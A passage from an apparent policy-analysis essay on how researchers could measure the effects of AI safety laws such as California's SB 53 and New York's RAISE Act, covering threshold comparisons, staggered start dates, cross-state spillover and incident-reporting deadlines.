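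That condition is hard to meet, because large developers also have more customers to lose and more journalists watching them. Higgins and colleagues found a similar problem in Kroenig's data. States with more nuclear weapons nearly always had stronger conventional forces too, so hardly any cases were suitable for separating the two advantages. The best comparison for SB 53 would be between developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, or within one developer before and after it crosses the threshold, but there may be very few cases of either kind.

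### Laws that start on different dates

When states adopt similar laws at different times, researchers can check whether behaviour changes first in the state that acts first. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Ziosi reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

This method works well for conduct that stays within a state, such as speeding. But a developer usually trains one model and releases it everywhere. Suppose five developers used to skip a safety test, and four of them start running it because of California's law. People in New York get the same tested models on the same day, a year before their own law takes effect. A researcher who compares the two states in 2026 will find no difference and may conclude that California's law failed. When New York's law takes effect, the four developers will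 already be running the test, so that law will seem to have failed too.

Researchers could avoid this by studying conduct that developers can vary from state to state. New York will require large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. If a developer reports an incident to New York on the third day and to California on the fourteenth, the deadlines are probably influencing when it reports, since a developer motivated only by a belief in openness would have little reason to delay its report to California.
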